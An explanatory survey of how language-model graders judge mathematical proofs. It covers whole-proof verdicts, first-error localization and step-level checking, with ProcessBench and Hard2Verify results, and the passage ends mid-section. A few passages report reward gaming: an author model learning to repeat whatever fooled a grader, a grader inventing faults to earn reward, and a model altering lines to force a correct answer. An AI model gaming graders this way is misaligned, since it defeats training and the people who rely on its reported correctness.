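# First-error localization and step-level checking in graders of mathematical proofs

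## What a proof grader can be asked to return

A proof grader is a language model that reads a mathematical proof written in ordinary sentences and symbols and judges whether it is valid. Researchers use graders to score models on benchmarks, to pick the best of several attempted proofs, and to supply the reward when training a model to write proofs. The proof usually comes from a language model too, called the author model.

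A proof grader can be asked to return one verdict on the whole proof, the first step that fails, or a judgment of every step. Requiring a grader to point to an error might make it pass fewer bad proofs, but it might also make it report errors in good ones. For some graders, the choice may affect little more than the format of the output.

### Why written proofs need graders

Many mathematics problems have a number as the answer, so a short program can compare it with the answer key without anyone reading the solution. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), which describes a proof-writing model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives two reasons why this check is not enough. A model can reach the right answer through bad logic or lucky mistakes, and a problem that asks for a proof often has no answer to compare.

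Right answers with wrong reasoning are common enough to matter. For *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), mathematicians with doctoral-level expertise read model-written solutions with correct final answers. They found reasoning errors in 3.5% of these solutions on grade-school problems, and in 32.2% and 51.8% on two collections of olympiad-level problems. The solutions came from open models of 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures are a poor guide to today's models, but the error rate rose with difficulty for every model that contributed solutions.

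One way around the difficulty is to use a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Someone must first translate the problem into that language, though. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of faulty reward checks, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out that Lean certifies only the formal statement, which may not capture the original problem. A person or a program still has to read proofs written in prose.

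### How a verdict becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning the author model writes several proofs of the same problem, the grader scores each one, and the training step makes the better-scored proofs more likely in future. A widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares each proof's reward rᵢ with the rewards of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

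A positive Aᵢ, the "advantage", pushes the model towards that proof and a negative one pushes it away.

Suppose the author model writes eight flawed proofs of a hard problem, and the grader passes one by mistake. That proof gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0. Its advantage is then about +2.6 and theirs about −0.4, so the model becomes more likely to repeat whatever set that proof apart, which may be a confident tone or a well-hidden gap. If the grader had failed all eight, every reward would have equalled the mean and the model would have learned nothing from the problem. In one-off grading the same mistake would produce one wrong mark, but in training the model can learn to cause it again.

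False rejections do harm by withholding reward from good work, but false acceptances can do more. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, introduced both kinds of error into a checker for arithmetic problems and found that consistent false rejections only delayed learning, while consistent false acceptances could stall or wreck it. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive conditions under which the reward keeps rising while correctness falls.

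### The three output formats

A grader that returns a *whole-proof verdict* makes one judgement on the entire proof. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, a 2025 study from NVIDIA, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues used a prompt of this kind that has the grader end with a one-paragraph summary and a "Yes" or "No". The verdict can also be a score. The DeepSeek grader gives 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for one with a fatal error or a critical gap. Such a grader may describe faults in its explanation, but it is not required to say where the proof first fails.

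In *first-error localization*, the grader must also locate the earliest error. In Zheng and colleagues' definition, the solution is divided into steps s₀, s₁, …, sₙ₋₁, and the grader returns the number of the earliest step that contains an error, or −1 if there is none. Some graders must quote the words that contain the error instead of giving a number. Another prompt in the NVIDIA study requires a direct quotation for every issue the grader reports.

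In *step-level checking*, the grader judges each step, and the proof passes only if every step passes. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) asks for a list with a yes or no for each step. This is the most informative of the three outputs because it determines the other two: the first "no" is the first error, and a list without a "no" is a pass. The list generally can't be reconstructed from the other outputs. For example, if a grader returns only "step 3" as the first error, we don't know whether it would accept step 4.

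It is not obvious how to grade the steps that follow an error. If step 3 finds x = 2 where the right value is x = 3, the algebra in step 4 may be correct but use the wrong number. Zheng and colleagues stop at the first error for this reason. Pandit and colleagues count every step that rests on an earlier error as wrong.

A grader whose output format covers only the whole proof may still read it step by step. The NVIDIA study also includes a prompt that tells the grader to examine the steps in order and stop as soon as one fails, yet the formal output is only a summary and a "Yes" or "No". The grader never has to report a location for the error that someone could mark as right or wrong.

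### Why pointing at an error might help, or hurt

The first argument for localization is that a grader can return "valid" from a general impression of competence, which a long proof in good style gives. Pandit and colleagues hypothesize that a grader that must label each step has to inspect each one more closely. They add that this should favour strong models, because a weak model may be unable to inspect the steps at all.

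A second argument for locating a fault is that somebody can then check it. A second reader has to start over if the grader returns only "invalid", but needs just a minute of arithmetic if it reports that step 3 is false and gives three numbers for which it fails. A flaw witness is a concrete exhibit of this kind, whether a false statement, a counterexample or a misapplied theorem. Shao and colleagues observe that reviewing a reported fault is easier than finding one, and they trained a second model to do the reviewing.

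They did this because their first grader was rewarded for predicting the experts' score, with no check on the faults it listed. On a flawed proof, it could therefore report a fault that did not exist, give the correct low score, and receive the full reward. Requiring a grader to name faults does not by itself ensure that those faults are real. Invented faults are worse on a valid proof, because they cause the grader to reject it. Allowing the grader to answer "no error" is meant to prevent this, but a grader told to look for problems may seldom give that answer.

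Step-level checking also gives a grader more chances to reject a valid proof. Suppose a proof passes only if every step passes, and the grader wrongly fails a correct step 5% of the time, independently at each step. A valid nine-step proof then passes with probability 0.95⁹, or about 63%, so the grader rejects more than a third of such proofs. It rejects fewer if its mistakes cluster in a few proofs. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that the all-steps-must-pass rule caused many of the false rejections in their experiment.

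A proof can consist of correct steps and still fail because it leaves out a case or proves something slightly different from the theorem. Pandit and colleagues instructed their human annotators to mark the conclusion as the error when a case was missing from the top level of a proof, since no concrete step was to blame. A grader that compares each line only with the lines before it could easily miss such an omission.

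### Three proofs of one inequality

A small example makes the differences visible. The claim is that for all positive numbers a, b and c,

S = a/b + b/c + c/a ≥ 3.

The claim is true. Here are three attempts to prove it.

> **Proof 1.** (1) The numbers a/b, b/c and c/a are positive and their product is 1. (2) By the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, their average is at least the cube root of their product, which is 1. (3) So their sum S is at least 3.

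> **Proof 2.** Let T = b/a + c/b + a/c. (1) For positive x and y, x/y + y/x ≥ 2, because (x − y)² ≥ 0. (2) Applying this to the pairs (a, b), (b, c) and (c, a) and adding the results gives S + T ≥ 6. (3) By symmetry, S = T. (4) So 2S ≥ 6, and S ≥ 3.

> **Proof 3.** (1) A standard smoothing argument shows that S is smallest when a = b = c. (2) There S = 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. (3) So S ≥ 3 always.

Proof 1 is valid. Proof 2 fails at step 3. At (a, b, c) = (1, 2, 3), S is 1/2 + 2/3 + 3 = 25/6, while T is 2 + 3/2 + 1/3 = 23/6. The mistake is a tempting one. Swapping two of the variables does turn S into T, so the two expressions take the same range of values, but that does not make them equal at any given point. A lazy spot check would miss the error as well, since

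S − T = (a − b)(b − c)(c − a) / (abc),

which is zero whenever two of the variables are equal. A grader that tries (1, 1, 2) gets 3.5 for both sums and may conclude that all is well. And the last line of the proof is true, so a grader that merely asks itself whether S ≥ 3 holds will find nothing to object to.

Proof 3 contains no false statement. Smoothing means replacing two unequal quantities by equal ones and showing that the expression does not go up. This works if one smooths the three ratios a/b, b/c and c/a, but not in general if one smooths the variables. For example, replacing a and b by their average takes (4, 1, 40) to (2.5, 2.5, 40) and raises S from about 14.0 to about 17.1. Proof 3 omits the choice between these two versions, which is the whole content of the proof.

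An accurate grader would return the following in each format. Steps are numbered from 1 (the benchmarks count from 0), and steps that rest on an error are judged by Pandit and colleagues' rule.

| | Whole-proof verdict | First-error localization | Step-level checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof 1 | valid | no error | yes, yes, yes: pass |
| Proof 2 | invalid | step 3 | yes, yes, no, no: fail |
| Proof 3, if a step need only be true | invalid | no error | yes, yes, yes: pass |
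| Proof 3, if a step must also have support | invalid | step 1 | no, yes, no: fail |

The formats give the same verdict on Proof 2, and localization adds a claim that anyone can test at (1, 2, 3). On Proof 3 their verdicts can differ. A grader with a whole-proof format may simply report that the text proves nothing. A grader that has to identify a faulty step must decide whether a true sentence can be an error. If its instructions suggest that it can't, the vague proof passes because it contains no false statement to quote.

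### What "first error" can mean

"First error" therefore needs a definition, and at least three are in use. It may mean the first false statement, the first statement without adequate support, or the first step that invalidates the proof. In Proof 2 these coincide, which is partly why it is an easy example, but two small changes separate them. Suppose step 1 asserts x/y + y/x ≥ 2 without giving a reason, and step 2 adds the remark that S + T = 8 at (1, 1, 2), where the true value is 7. A strict reader now finds the first unsupported claim in step 1. The first false statement is the remark in step 2, which nothing later depends on. The step that invalidates the proof is still step 3. Three graders could each reject this proof for a real fault, and at most one of them would match the answer key.

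Existing instructions differ on what counts as an error. Zheng and colleagues count any missing justification that affects the solution's validity, and leave the rest to the annotators' expertise. Pandit and colleagues told their annotators to fail unfounded leaps and to record every error, however minor. Yet their prompt for the graders defines a correct step as one whose content is correct and consistent with what came before, and does not explicitly mention support. A grader following that prompt literally would pass Proof 3, but an annotator following the annotation rules would fail it.

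The prompts in the NVIDIA study differ in a similar way. The one that requires quotations separates critical errors, which break the logical chain, from justification gaps, where the claim may be true but the argument for it is incomplete. The grader skips whatever depends on a critical error, but when it finds a justification gap, it assumes the claim is true and reads on. Under this prompt, step 3 of Proof 2 would be a critical error and step 1 of Proof 3 would be a justification gap, and a proof containing either would not count as correct. The yes-or-no prompt described earlier is more lenient, since it counts a proof as correct if it would earn at least five points out of seven. A harmless miscalculation like the 8 above could pass under that prompt, but Pandit and colleagues' annotators would have to mark it.

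### Counting the mistakes

To compare graders one needs the right answers, usually from human experts, and a way to count. Take an invented test of 100 proofs, 20 valid and 80 flawed, with these results:

| | Grader passes it | Grader fails it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid proofs | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Flawed proofs | 16 | 64 (right step named in 48) | 80 |

A *false acceptance* is a flawed proof that the grader passes, and the rate here is 16/80, or 20%. A *false rejection* is a valid proof that the grader fails, and the rate is 2/20, or 10%. Many papers call a false acceptance a "false positive", but in a paper where "positive" means that the grader has found an error, a false positive is a false rejection. The count also depends on what a pass is supposed to certify. Gupta and Joshi note that passing a correct answer reached by flawed steps is a false acceptance only if the designer wanted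 valid reasoning.

*Precision* is the share of accepted proofs that are valid, here 18 of 34, or 53%. *Recall* is the share of valid proofs that the grader accepts, here 18 of 20, or 90%. Recall equals one minus the false rejection rate. Precision depends heavily on the mix of valid and flawed proofs. With the same error rates on 80 valid and 20 flawed proofs, the grader would accept 72 valid and 4 flawed ones, for a precision of 95%.

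*Exact accuracy* counts a grade as correct only if the grader passes a valid proof or names the right step in a flawed one. Here the grader does so for 18 + 48 = 66 proofs out of 100, although its verdict is right for 82. For the other 16, it rejected a flawed proof but named the wrong step. Some of those rejections may be luck, and some may come from a different reading of "first error".

Finally, *balanced F1* is the harmonic mean of the grader's accuracy on correct items and its accuracy on incorrect ones:

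balanced F1 = 2pq / (p + q).

For the plain verdicts, p is 0.90 and q is 0.80, so their harmonic mean is 0.85. If a flawed proof counts only when the grader names the right step, q drops to 48/80 = 0.60 and the score to 0.72. The harmonic mean is low when either rate is low. A grader that marks every proof as flawed would be right 80% of the time on this test and have no false acceptances, but its balanced F1 would be zero. Zheng and colleagues call this measure "F1", but elsewhere, including in the NVIDIA study, "F1" means the harmonic mean of precision and recall. By that definition, the grader in the table scores 0.67.

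A grader can score well on one measure and badly on another. Mahdavi and colleagues had GPT-5 grade 48 attempted proofs of two hard problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. All 48 were flawed, and GPT-5 passed seven. Its accuracy was therefore roughly 85% (41 of 48), but its precision was zero because none of the proofs it passed were correct.

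## ProcessBench and the task of naming the earliest mistake

Papers on first-error localization commonly report a score on ProcessBench, the benchmark that Zheng and colleagues released in December 2024. The task is older and began as a way to label training data for graders.

### Labels that stop at the first mistake

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) compared two ways of training a model to pick the best of many solutions to a competition problem. An outcome reward model learns from whether each solution's final answer was right. A process reward model learns to score every step, which requires labelled steps. For OpenAI's dataset, PRM800K, human labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, with neutral covering steps that were technically valid but misleading or unpromising. The dataset has 800,000 labels on 75,000 model-written solutions.

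The process reward model was trained only on the steps up to the first incorrect one. This simplified the comparison, because both models' labels indicated that a bad solution contained a mistake, but only the process reward model's labels marked where it was. It also limited the labelling work. Lightman and colleagues argue that without an answer key, deciding whether a solution is correct amounts to looking for its first mistake. That is true of a careful reader who starts at the top and stops at the first mistake, but a language model asked for a verdict may not check the solution that way, so the output format could matter.

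To score a whole solution, they multiplied the model's probabilities that each step was correct. When choosing among many sampled solutions, the process reward model picked one with the right answer for 78% of the test problems, clearly beating the outcome reward model. But this test measured only whether the final answers were correct. A model can rank solutions well and still misidentify the step that contains the error, and a survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), treats these as different abilities that need to be measured separately.

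### Models that could fix mistakes but not find them

The first broad test of localization by prompted models came from outside mathematics. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) introduced BIG-Bench Mistake, a dataset of 2,186 worked solutions by Google's PaLM 2, each marked with its first logical mistake, if any. Its five tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically or tracking shuffled objects, are easy for people to check, and annotators without special training agreed almost perfectly on the four tasks that people labelled. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, was exactly right on only 53% of the solutions.

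The models failed at finding mistakes but were much better at correcting them. When Tyen and colleagues told a model where the mistake was and had it continue from there, final results improved on all five tasks, with little damage to solutions that had been right.

The same study compared first-error localization with step-level checking. GPT-4 scored 40% when it read the whole solution and named a step, 53% when it gave a yes or no on each step, and 43% when it reasoned at length about each step before judging it. The effect of this reasoning varied widely by task, raising GPT-4's score from 65% to 91% on the shuffled objects and cutting it from 68% to 10% on logical deduction.

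Most of the solutions contain a mistake, so the averages also favour a grader that reports many. Checking each step at length may have found more mistakes than naming a step did, but it was considerably less accurate on the solutions without one. Tyen and colleagues suspect that every extra judgement is another chance to wrongly report a mistake, so small error rates multiply as described earlier.

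These 2023 results are out of date. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) tested reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, on BIG-Bench Mistake and found that they could identify errors on tasks where conventional models had done poorly.

### How ProcessBench works

ProcessBench brought the task back to mathematics, with harder problems. Zheng and colleagues had twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families write solutions to problems from four public collections, then selected equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers.

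| Source | Cases | Contain an error | Contain an error but reach the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 400 | 207 | 7 |
| MATH (competition) | 1,000 | 594 | 94 |
| OlympiadBench | 1,000 | 661 | 161 |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad) | 1,000 | 759 | 259 |
| Total | 3,400 | 2,221 | 521 |

The models that wrote the solutions divided them very differently, some into fragments and others into a few long blocks. Zheng and colleagues therefore had a Qwen model redo the paragraph breaks so that each paragraph held roughly one complete step. They discarded any solution whose final answer changed in the process.

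Three experts then looked for the earliest wrong paragraph in each solution. They could see a reference solution, because even doctoral students in mathematics had hesitated without one. If the three disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth expert joined until three agreed. About 30% of all solutions were dropped because no three of the five experts agreed.

A general model receives a prompt with the problem and the numbered paragraphs of a solution, and answers with one index, or −1 for no error. One test case asks for the whole number n between 0 and 180 with cos n° = cos 568°. Paragraph 2 of the solution claims that cos θ = cos(180° − θ). The reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview tried θ = 30°, found that the two sides had opposite signs, and answered 2. This counterexample is a flaw witness, but the benchmark scores only the index. A process reward model scores each step without such a prompt,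 and the first step it judges incorrect counts as its answer.

The main score is balanced F1, averaged over the four collections, and it counts an error as found only if the model names the exact step. The table lists this score for some of the models in the original paper, along with the two accuracies used to compute F1 on Omni-MATH.

| Model | Average balanced F1 | Omni-MATH: right step named in flawed solutions | Omni-MATH: valid solutions passed |
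|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-7B (process reward model) | 31.5 | 14.2% | 73.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K (process reward model) | 56.5 | 29.8% | 86.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B (prompted) | 45.5 | 19.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-4o (prompted) | 61.9 | 45.2% | 65.6% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview (prompted) | 71.5 | 55.7% | 68.0% |
| o1-mini (prompted) | 87.9 | 74.8% | 91.7% |

The best prompted models did far better than the process reward models. Zheng and colleagues attributed this to the prompted models' chance to think before judging each step. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, led by a wide margin and did well at both finding errors and accepting valid solutions. GPT-4o found many more errors than Qwen2.5-Math-72B, which accepted nearly every solution, but GPT-4o also rejected a third of the valid ones.

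QwQ's score of 71.5, which puts it ahead of GPT-4o, comes from a majority vote over eight answers. When each model gives only one answer per problem, generated by always taking the most likely next word, QwQ averages about 49 and GPT-4o averages 61.9.

Nearly every model in the table does worse on flawed solutions than on valid ones, and *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) also describes error detection as generally the harder part of the task. Some of this gap comes from the scoring, since a model only has to answer −1 for a valid solution but has to pick the right paragraph out of eight or nine for a flawed one.

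### A good chance of success is not validity

The two process reward models in the table have the same size and very different scores, and the main reason is probably their labels. One learned from the human labels in PRM800K. The makers of Math-Shepherd avoided human labelling by having a language model continue each partial solution several times:

score of step t ≈ (continuations from step t that reach the right answer) / (continuations sampled)

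This estimates how likely the solution is to reach the correct final answer, which is weak evidence of whether the step is valid. Suppose the claim in Proof 2 from the previous section is turned into a question: what is the smallest value of S? The answer is 3. Step 3 falsely states that S = T, but a model continuing from there will naturally write 2S ≥ 6 and answer 3, so the false step gets a score near 1. A valid first step on a very hard problem scores only 0.05 if the continuing model succeeds from there one time in twenty. A stronger model would give the same step a higher score.

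Zheng and colleagues object both that the labels depend on which model writes the continuations and that models often reach right answers through bad steps. Older definitions had already combined a step's correctness with whether it still allowed a correct solution. According to *AutoPRM* (2024), Uesato and colleagues in 2022 counted a step as a significant error if it was incorrect or if reaching the correct solution would require revising it.

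Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, also learn from final answers but do without the continuations. Their model estimates, for each t, the probability pₜ that the solution contains an error somewhere in its first t steps. It then combines these into one probability for the whole solution:

P = w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ, with wₜ proportional to exp(pₜ/α)

Training pushes P towards 1 if the final answer was wrong and towards 0 if it was right. Because the largest pₜ gets the most weight, one bad step can be enough to mark a whole solution as wrong. Taking only the maximum worked badly, because the model learned to judge only at the last step, where it could see everything, and in effect went back to grading whole solutions.

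Their method scored 40.2 on ProcessBench, against 27.8 for Math-Shepherd's labels on the same base model. Training that base model on PRM800K produced the 56.5 in the table above, so human labels still gave the best result, although the training problems also differed.

In another experiment, Jia and colleagues reduced the PRM800K labels to one per solution, recording only whether it contained a bad step. At the value of α that did best on ProcessBench, the resulting model performed nearly as well as one trained on the full step labels. Knowing where the mistakes are may therefore matter less in training than having an accurate label for whether there are any, which final answers often fail to provide.

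### Letting the grader see a correct solution

If graders miss mistakes because they can't solve the problem themselves, a correct solution should help a lot. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar tested this in *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025), using six models and two sets of wrong solutions, 1,002 to grade-school problems and 2,077 from PRM800K. Each model had to name the first wrong step under three conditions: with only the problem and the wrong solution, with the reference solution added, and with a corrected version of the wrong solution instead of the reference.

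The model first corrected the wrong solution using the reference solution, keeping the original method and changing only what it had to. A reference may take three steps where the student takes six and introduces an unknown x, so comparing the two directly doesn't show where the student went wrong. A minimal correction lines up with the student's solution, so the two should first differ at the mistake.

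| Right step named | Grade school: alone / reference / corrected | PRM800K: alone / reference / corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 18% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 54% / 64% / 65% | 39% / 44% / 49% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 50% / 62% / 65% | 24% / 40% / 48% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 45% / 30% / 19% | 22% / 29% / 21% |

The reference helped most models and the corrected version usually helped more, but even then the best model found only about half the mistakes in PRM800K. Qwen2.5-72B-Math often left the mistake in place and changed later lines to force the right final answer. It did this even in a case where it could solve the problem on its own, including the step in question.

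Across models, the ability to solve a problem was only weakly related to the ability to find the mistake in someone else's attempt. When a solution rested on a misunderstanding of the question, the models tended to name a step well after the actual first error, perhaps because a misreading isn't visible until a later line uses it.

The study's title is now too strong. The study included no reasoning models like o1, and o1-mini had already named the right step in 75% to 89% of the flawed ProcessBench solutions, depending on the collection, without seeing a reference. Every solution in the study was wrong, so the results don't show whether a reference or a corrected version would lead a grader to reject valid work.

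### Reading ahead

Much of the 2026 work on ProcessBench concerns small trained models. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a Global Perspective Process Reward Model. An ordinary process reward model judges a step from the problem and the text so far. GPRM also uses the later steps and its own verdicts on the earlier ones. Before marking a step correct or incorrect, it writes a short analysis of whether the step fits what came before, whether later steps use it reasonably, whether it helps solve the problem, and whether it is correct in itself.

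The 4-billion-parameter version of GPRM scores 74.3 and the 14-billion-parameter version scores 75.8. GenPRM-7B, an earlier model that also writes out its reasoning, ties with the smaller version. Both versions of GPRM score below GPT-4o on grade-school problems but far above it on Omni-MATH, where each scores about 75 and GPT-4o scores 53.5. The highest score in Zhang and colleagues' comparison is o1-mini's 87.9, but the comparison includes no frontier model from 2026, so it shows little about what the strongest graders can do today.

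Hiding the later steps from an early version of the 4B GPRM lowered its score from 72.3 to 56.3, and hiding its own earlier verdicts lowered it to 61.1. Zhang and colleagues explain the larger drop by noting that a model-written solution may contain a failed attempt that later steps abandon, and a grader that can't see those steps marks the attempt as the first error. With the later steps hidden, the model named the wrong step in 37.6% of cases, against 15.7% with them visible. The drop may overstate the value of reading ahead if the model was unprepared for truncated input. Still, written proofs give a grader similar reasons to read on, since many authors state a lemma, use it, and prove it a page later.

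Some of the remaining disagreement with the answer key may concern what counts as an error. *LeanPRM* (2026) presents a grader trained on labels from the proof assistant Lean. These labels mark the first unjustified step, even if the gap is too harmless to count as an error on ProcessBench. The grader flagged a step before the reference step in 158 cases at an early training checkpoint and in 379 at a late one.

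The paper attributes most of its grader's shortfall on ProcessBench to this difference in convention but does not test the explanation. The grader may instead have become too prone to marking correct steps as wrong. Labels from Lean also contain errors. In one example, a sound step is labeled a misapplied theorem because its Lean translation cites a library lemma in a form that the installed version does not accept.

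### The distance from proof grading

Every ProcessBench solution has a final answer that can be compared with a key, and 1,700 of the 2,221 flawed solutions get that answer wrong. In those cases, a grader that solves the problem itself can detect that there is a mistake before examining any steps. The 521 flawed solutions with right answers are closer to proof grading, where the last line is usually the theorem and looks fine. The published scores don't report these solutions separately.

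Some of the models that wrote the solutions had only 1.5 billion parameters, and the solutions average between five and nine steps. Later benchmarks found that scores drop on longer and harder proofs by stronger models. The annotation rule also removed many contested cases, so an argument vague enough for experts to place the error in different paragraphs was unlikely to be included. Even among the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that remained, the first three experts agreed on the error's location less than half the time.

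ProcessBench also doesn't show whether naming a step makes a grader stricter. Zheng and colleagues always required an index and never ran the same models on the same solutions asking only for "valid" or "invalid". The accuracy they report on flawed solutions doesn't give a false acceptance rate either, because a grader that rejects a flawed solution but names the wrong step scores zero, just like one that accepts it.

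## Hard2Verify and the labelling of every step

Pandit and colleagues released Hard2Verify in October 2025 to test graders on olympiad proofs written by some of the strongest models of the day. ProcessBench contains few such proofs. Experts labelled every step of every proof, and the graders had to do the same. The results therefore show how often a grader passes a flawed proof and how often it rejects one at the wrong step, two failures that a ProcessBench score combines.

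### Two hundred proofs with a label on every step

The Salesforce team collected 80 problems, none of them public before July 2024, from ten competitions. Nearly half come from International Mathematical Olympiad shortlists, and twelve come from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote one solution per problem, without web search or code, and divided it into steps. The team removed unsuitable solutions, including some with only a few long, dense steps, which left 200. Of these, 78.5% answer open-ended questions, which a grader can't mark just by comparing the final answer with one it has memorized.

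The labelling took more than 500 hours. Of the 52 annotators, 35 had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. A first pass over one solution took 90 minutes on average, and every solution went through three rounds of review, each taking about an hour. The annotators had the official solutions and could use software, including language models, as an aid.

Hard2Verify labels 1,080 of its 1,860 steps correct and 780 wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right but produced only 4 fully correct solutions out of 72. Across all three models that wrote the solutions, the published percentages imply 42 correct solutions and 158 flawed ones, so any false rejection rate on Hard2Verify is based on only 42 proofs.

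The rule that a step is wrong if it relies on an earlier error affects the scores considerably. The flawed solutions contain almost five wrong steps each, and presumably many of those steps only inherit a mistake. A grader that catches the original error and also fails every step built on it gets credit for each of those steps, while one that stops at the original error gets credit only for that step.

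### Three scores from two prompts

Pandit and colleagues score graders on three tasks. In the step-level task, the grader labels each step yes or no, and the score pools all the steps. For the response-level score, a solution passes if all of these labels are yes. The first-error task has its own prompt and works as in ProcessBench. The table gives balanced F1 for some of the 29 graders.

| Grader | Each step | Whole response (derived) | First error |
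|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.83 | 89.52 | 69.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.09 | 85.46 | 52.46 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 74.64 | 83.71 | 60.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.37 | 73.44 | 39.30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.66 | 33.55 | 21.29 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.37 | 28.16 | 2.50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (process reward model) | 35.50 | 64.91 | 37.28 |

GPT-5 is much better at deciding whether a solution contains an error than at naming the first one. Part of that 20-point gap comes from the change of prompt. The every-step labels alone allow a cleaner comparison, since they contain both a verdict and a first error. Converted from percentages to counts, they give these results:

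| Grader | Flawed, passed | Flawed, rejected at another step | Flawed, rejected at the right step | Valid, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10 | 41 | 107 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15 | 62 | 81 | 8 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 32 | 45 | 81 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 55 | 38 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 126 | 22 | 10 | 1 |

GPT-5's false acceptance rate is 10 out of 158, or about 6%. When it misses the annotated first error, it usually still rejects the solution but marks a different step as the first error. Some of these rejections may be correct only by chance. Others may reflect the mismatch, described earlier, between the annotators' rules and the graders' prompt.

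The weak graders pass nearly everything. GPT-4.1 accepts 80% of the flawed solutions. Llama-3.3-70B passes 98% of the correct steps and 90% of the wrong ones, and with the first-error prompt it identifies the right step in 2 of 158 flawed solutions. It scored 58.0 on ProcessBench. Pandit and colleagues note that the graders' ranking roughly follows their ability to solve hard problems, and suggest that a grader may need a certain level of that ability to catch mistakes at all.

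The process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on Hard2Verify's first-error task. It passes 78% of the wrong steps, yet it also rejects 44% of the valid solutions, because one low step score is enough to fail a proof. These percentages are consistent with a test on only 100 solutions, 18 of them valid. The drop has several causes, since Hard2Verify has harder problems, stronger models writing the solutions, and stricter labels than ProcessBench.

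### Does labelling every step help find the first error?

Pandit and colleagues had 23 prompted graders look for the first error in two ways, by naming it directly and by labelling every step. Compared with naming it directly, taking the first error from the step labels raised balanced F1 for 12 graders and lowered it for 11.

The published figures are enough to recover the two rates behind each score. The last two columns of this table show how many of the 42 valid solutions each grader passed, and in how many of the 158 flawed ones it named the right step. The number before each arrow is for the first-error prompt, and the number after is for the every-step prompt.

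| Grader | Balanced F1 | Change | Valid, passed | Flawed, right step named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.72 → 75.66 | +5.94 | 33 → 36 | 99 → 107 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.46 → 62.78 | +10.32 | 22 → 34 | 83 → 81 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 45.28 → 57.75 | +12.47 | 22 → 38 | 63 → 67 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 60.04 → 63.25 | +3.21 | 36 → 34 | 73 → 82 |
| o4-Mini | 57.62 → 53.35 | −4.27 | 39 → 41 | 66 → 58 |
| GPT-4.1 | 21.29 → 11.89 | −9.40 | 39 → 41 | 19 → 10 |
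| Seed-OSS-36B | 45.18 → 33.55 | −11.63 | 37 → 41 | 48 → 32 |

GPT-5 fits the authors' hypothesis that labelling favours strong models by making them inspect each step more closely. But gpt-oss-20B and Seed-OSS-36B score almost the same with the first-error prompt and 24 points apart with labelling. OpenAI's o4-Mini, which has the fourth-best score of the 23 models with the first-error prompt, does worse with labelling, while the very weak Llama-3.3-70B gains almost five points by locating six errors correctly instead of two. If "strong" meant good at labelling steps, the hypothesis would better fit gpt-oss-20B, which labels steps much better than Seed-OSS-36B, but it would also be nearly circular, because the first error is read off those labels.

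The counts are a bigger problem for the hypothesis that labelling every step makes graders inspect proofs more closely. Closer inspection should turn up more errors, but Gemini 2.5 Pro found slightly fewer with the every-step prompt. Its whole gain came from rejecting fewer valid solutions, as did most of gpt-oss-20B's. Of the 23 graders, 19 passed more valid solutions when they labelled every step, but only 10 located more errors and 13 located fewer. GPT-5-Mini is one of the few that behaved as the hypothesis predicts, finding more errors and becoming slightly harsher on valid solutions.

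This also goes against the worry that more judgements mean more chances to reject a good proof. The wording of the prompts may be responsible. The first-error prompt first tells the grader to "identify the first incorrect step in the solution", which suggests that there is one, and only later allows it to answer −1. The every-step prompt is neutral about whether the solution contains a mistake. Since the wording and the output format changed together, the experiment can't separate their effects. With 42 valid solutions, the smaller differences could also easily be noise.

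The large losses come partly from how balanced F1 is calculated, since it is a harmonic mean and depends mostly on the lower of the two rates. Seed-OSS-36B accepted four more valid solutions but located sixteen fewer errors, so the plain average of its two rates barely moved while its balanced F1 fell by almost twelve points. Pandit and colleagues advise trying both prompts on the grader one intends to use, which seems right given the mixed results.

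There is also some evidence that a model can comment on a step without really checking it. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, a study with two of the Hard2Verify authors among its own, examined mistakes that the small model Qwen3-8B made on ProcessBench. When it accepted a wrong step, its comment tended to repeat the faulty calculation instead of redoing it. The researchers suspected that the model was already leaning towards a verdict before it began to comment. To test this, they recorded its internal activations at the paragraph break just before each comment and computed

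d = (average before correct rejections) − (average before false acceptances).

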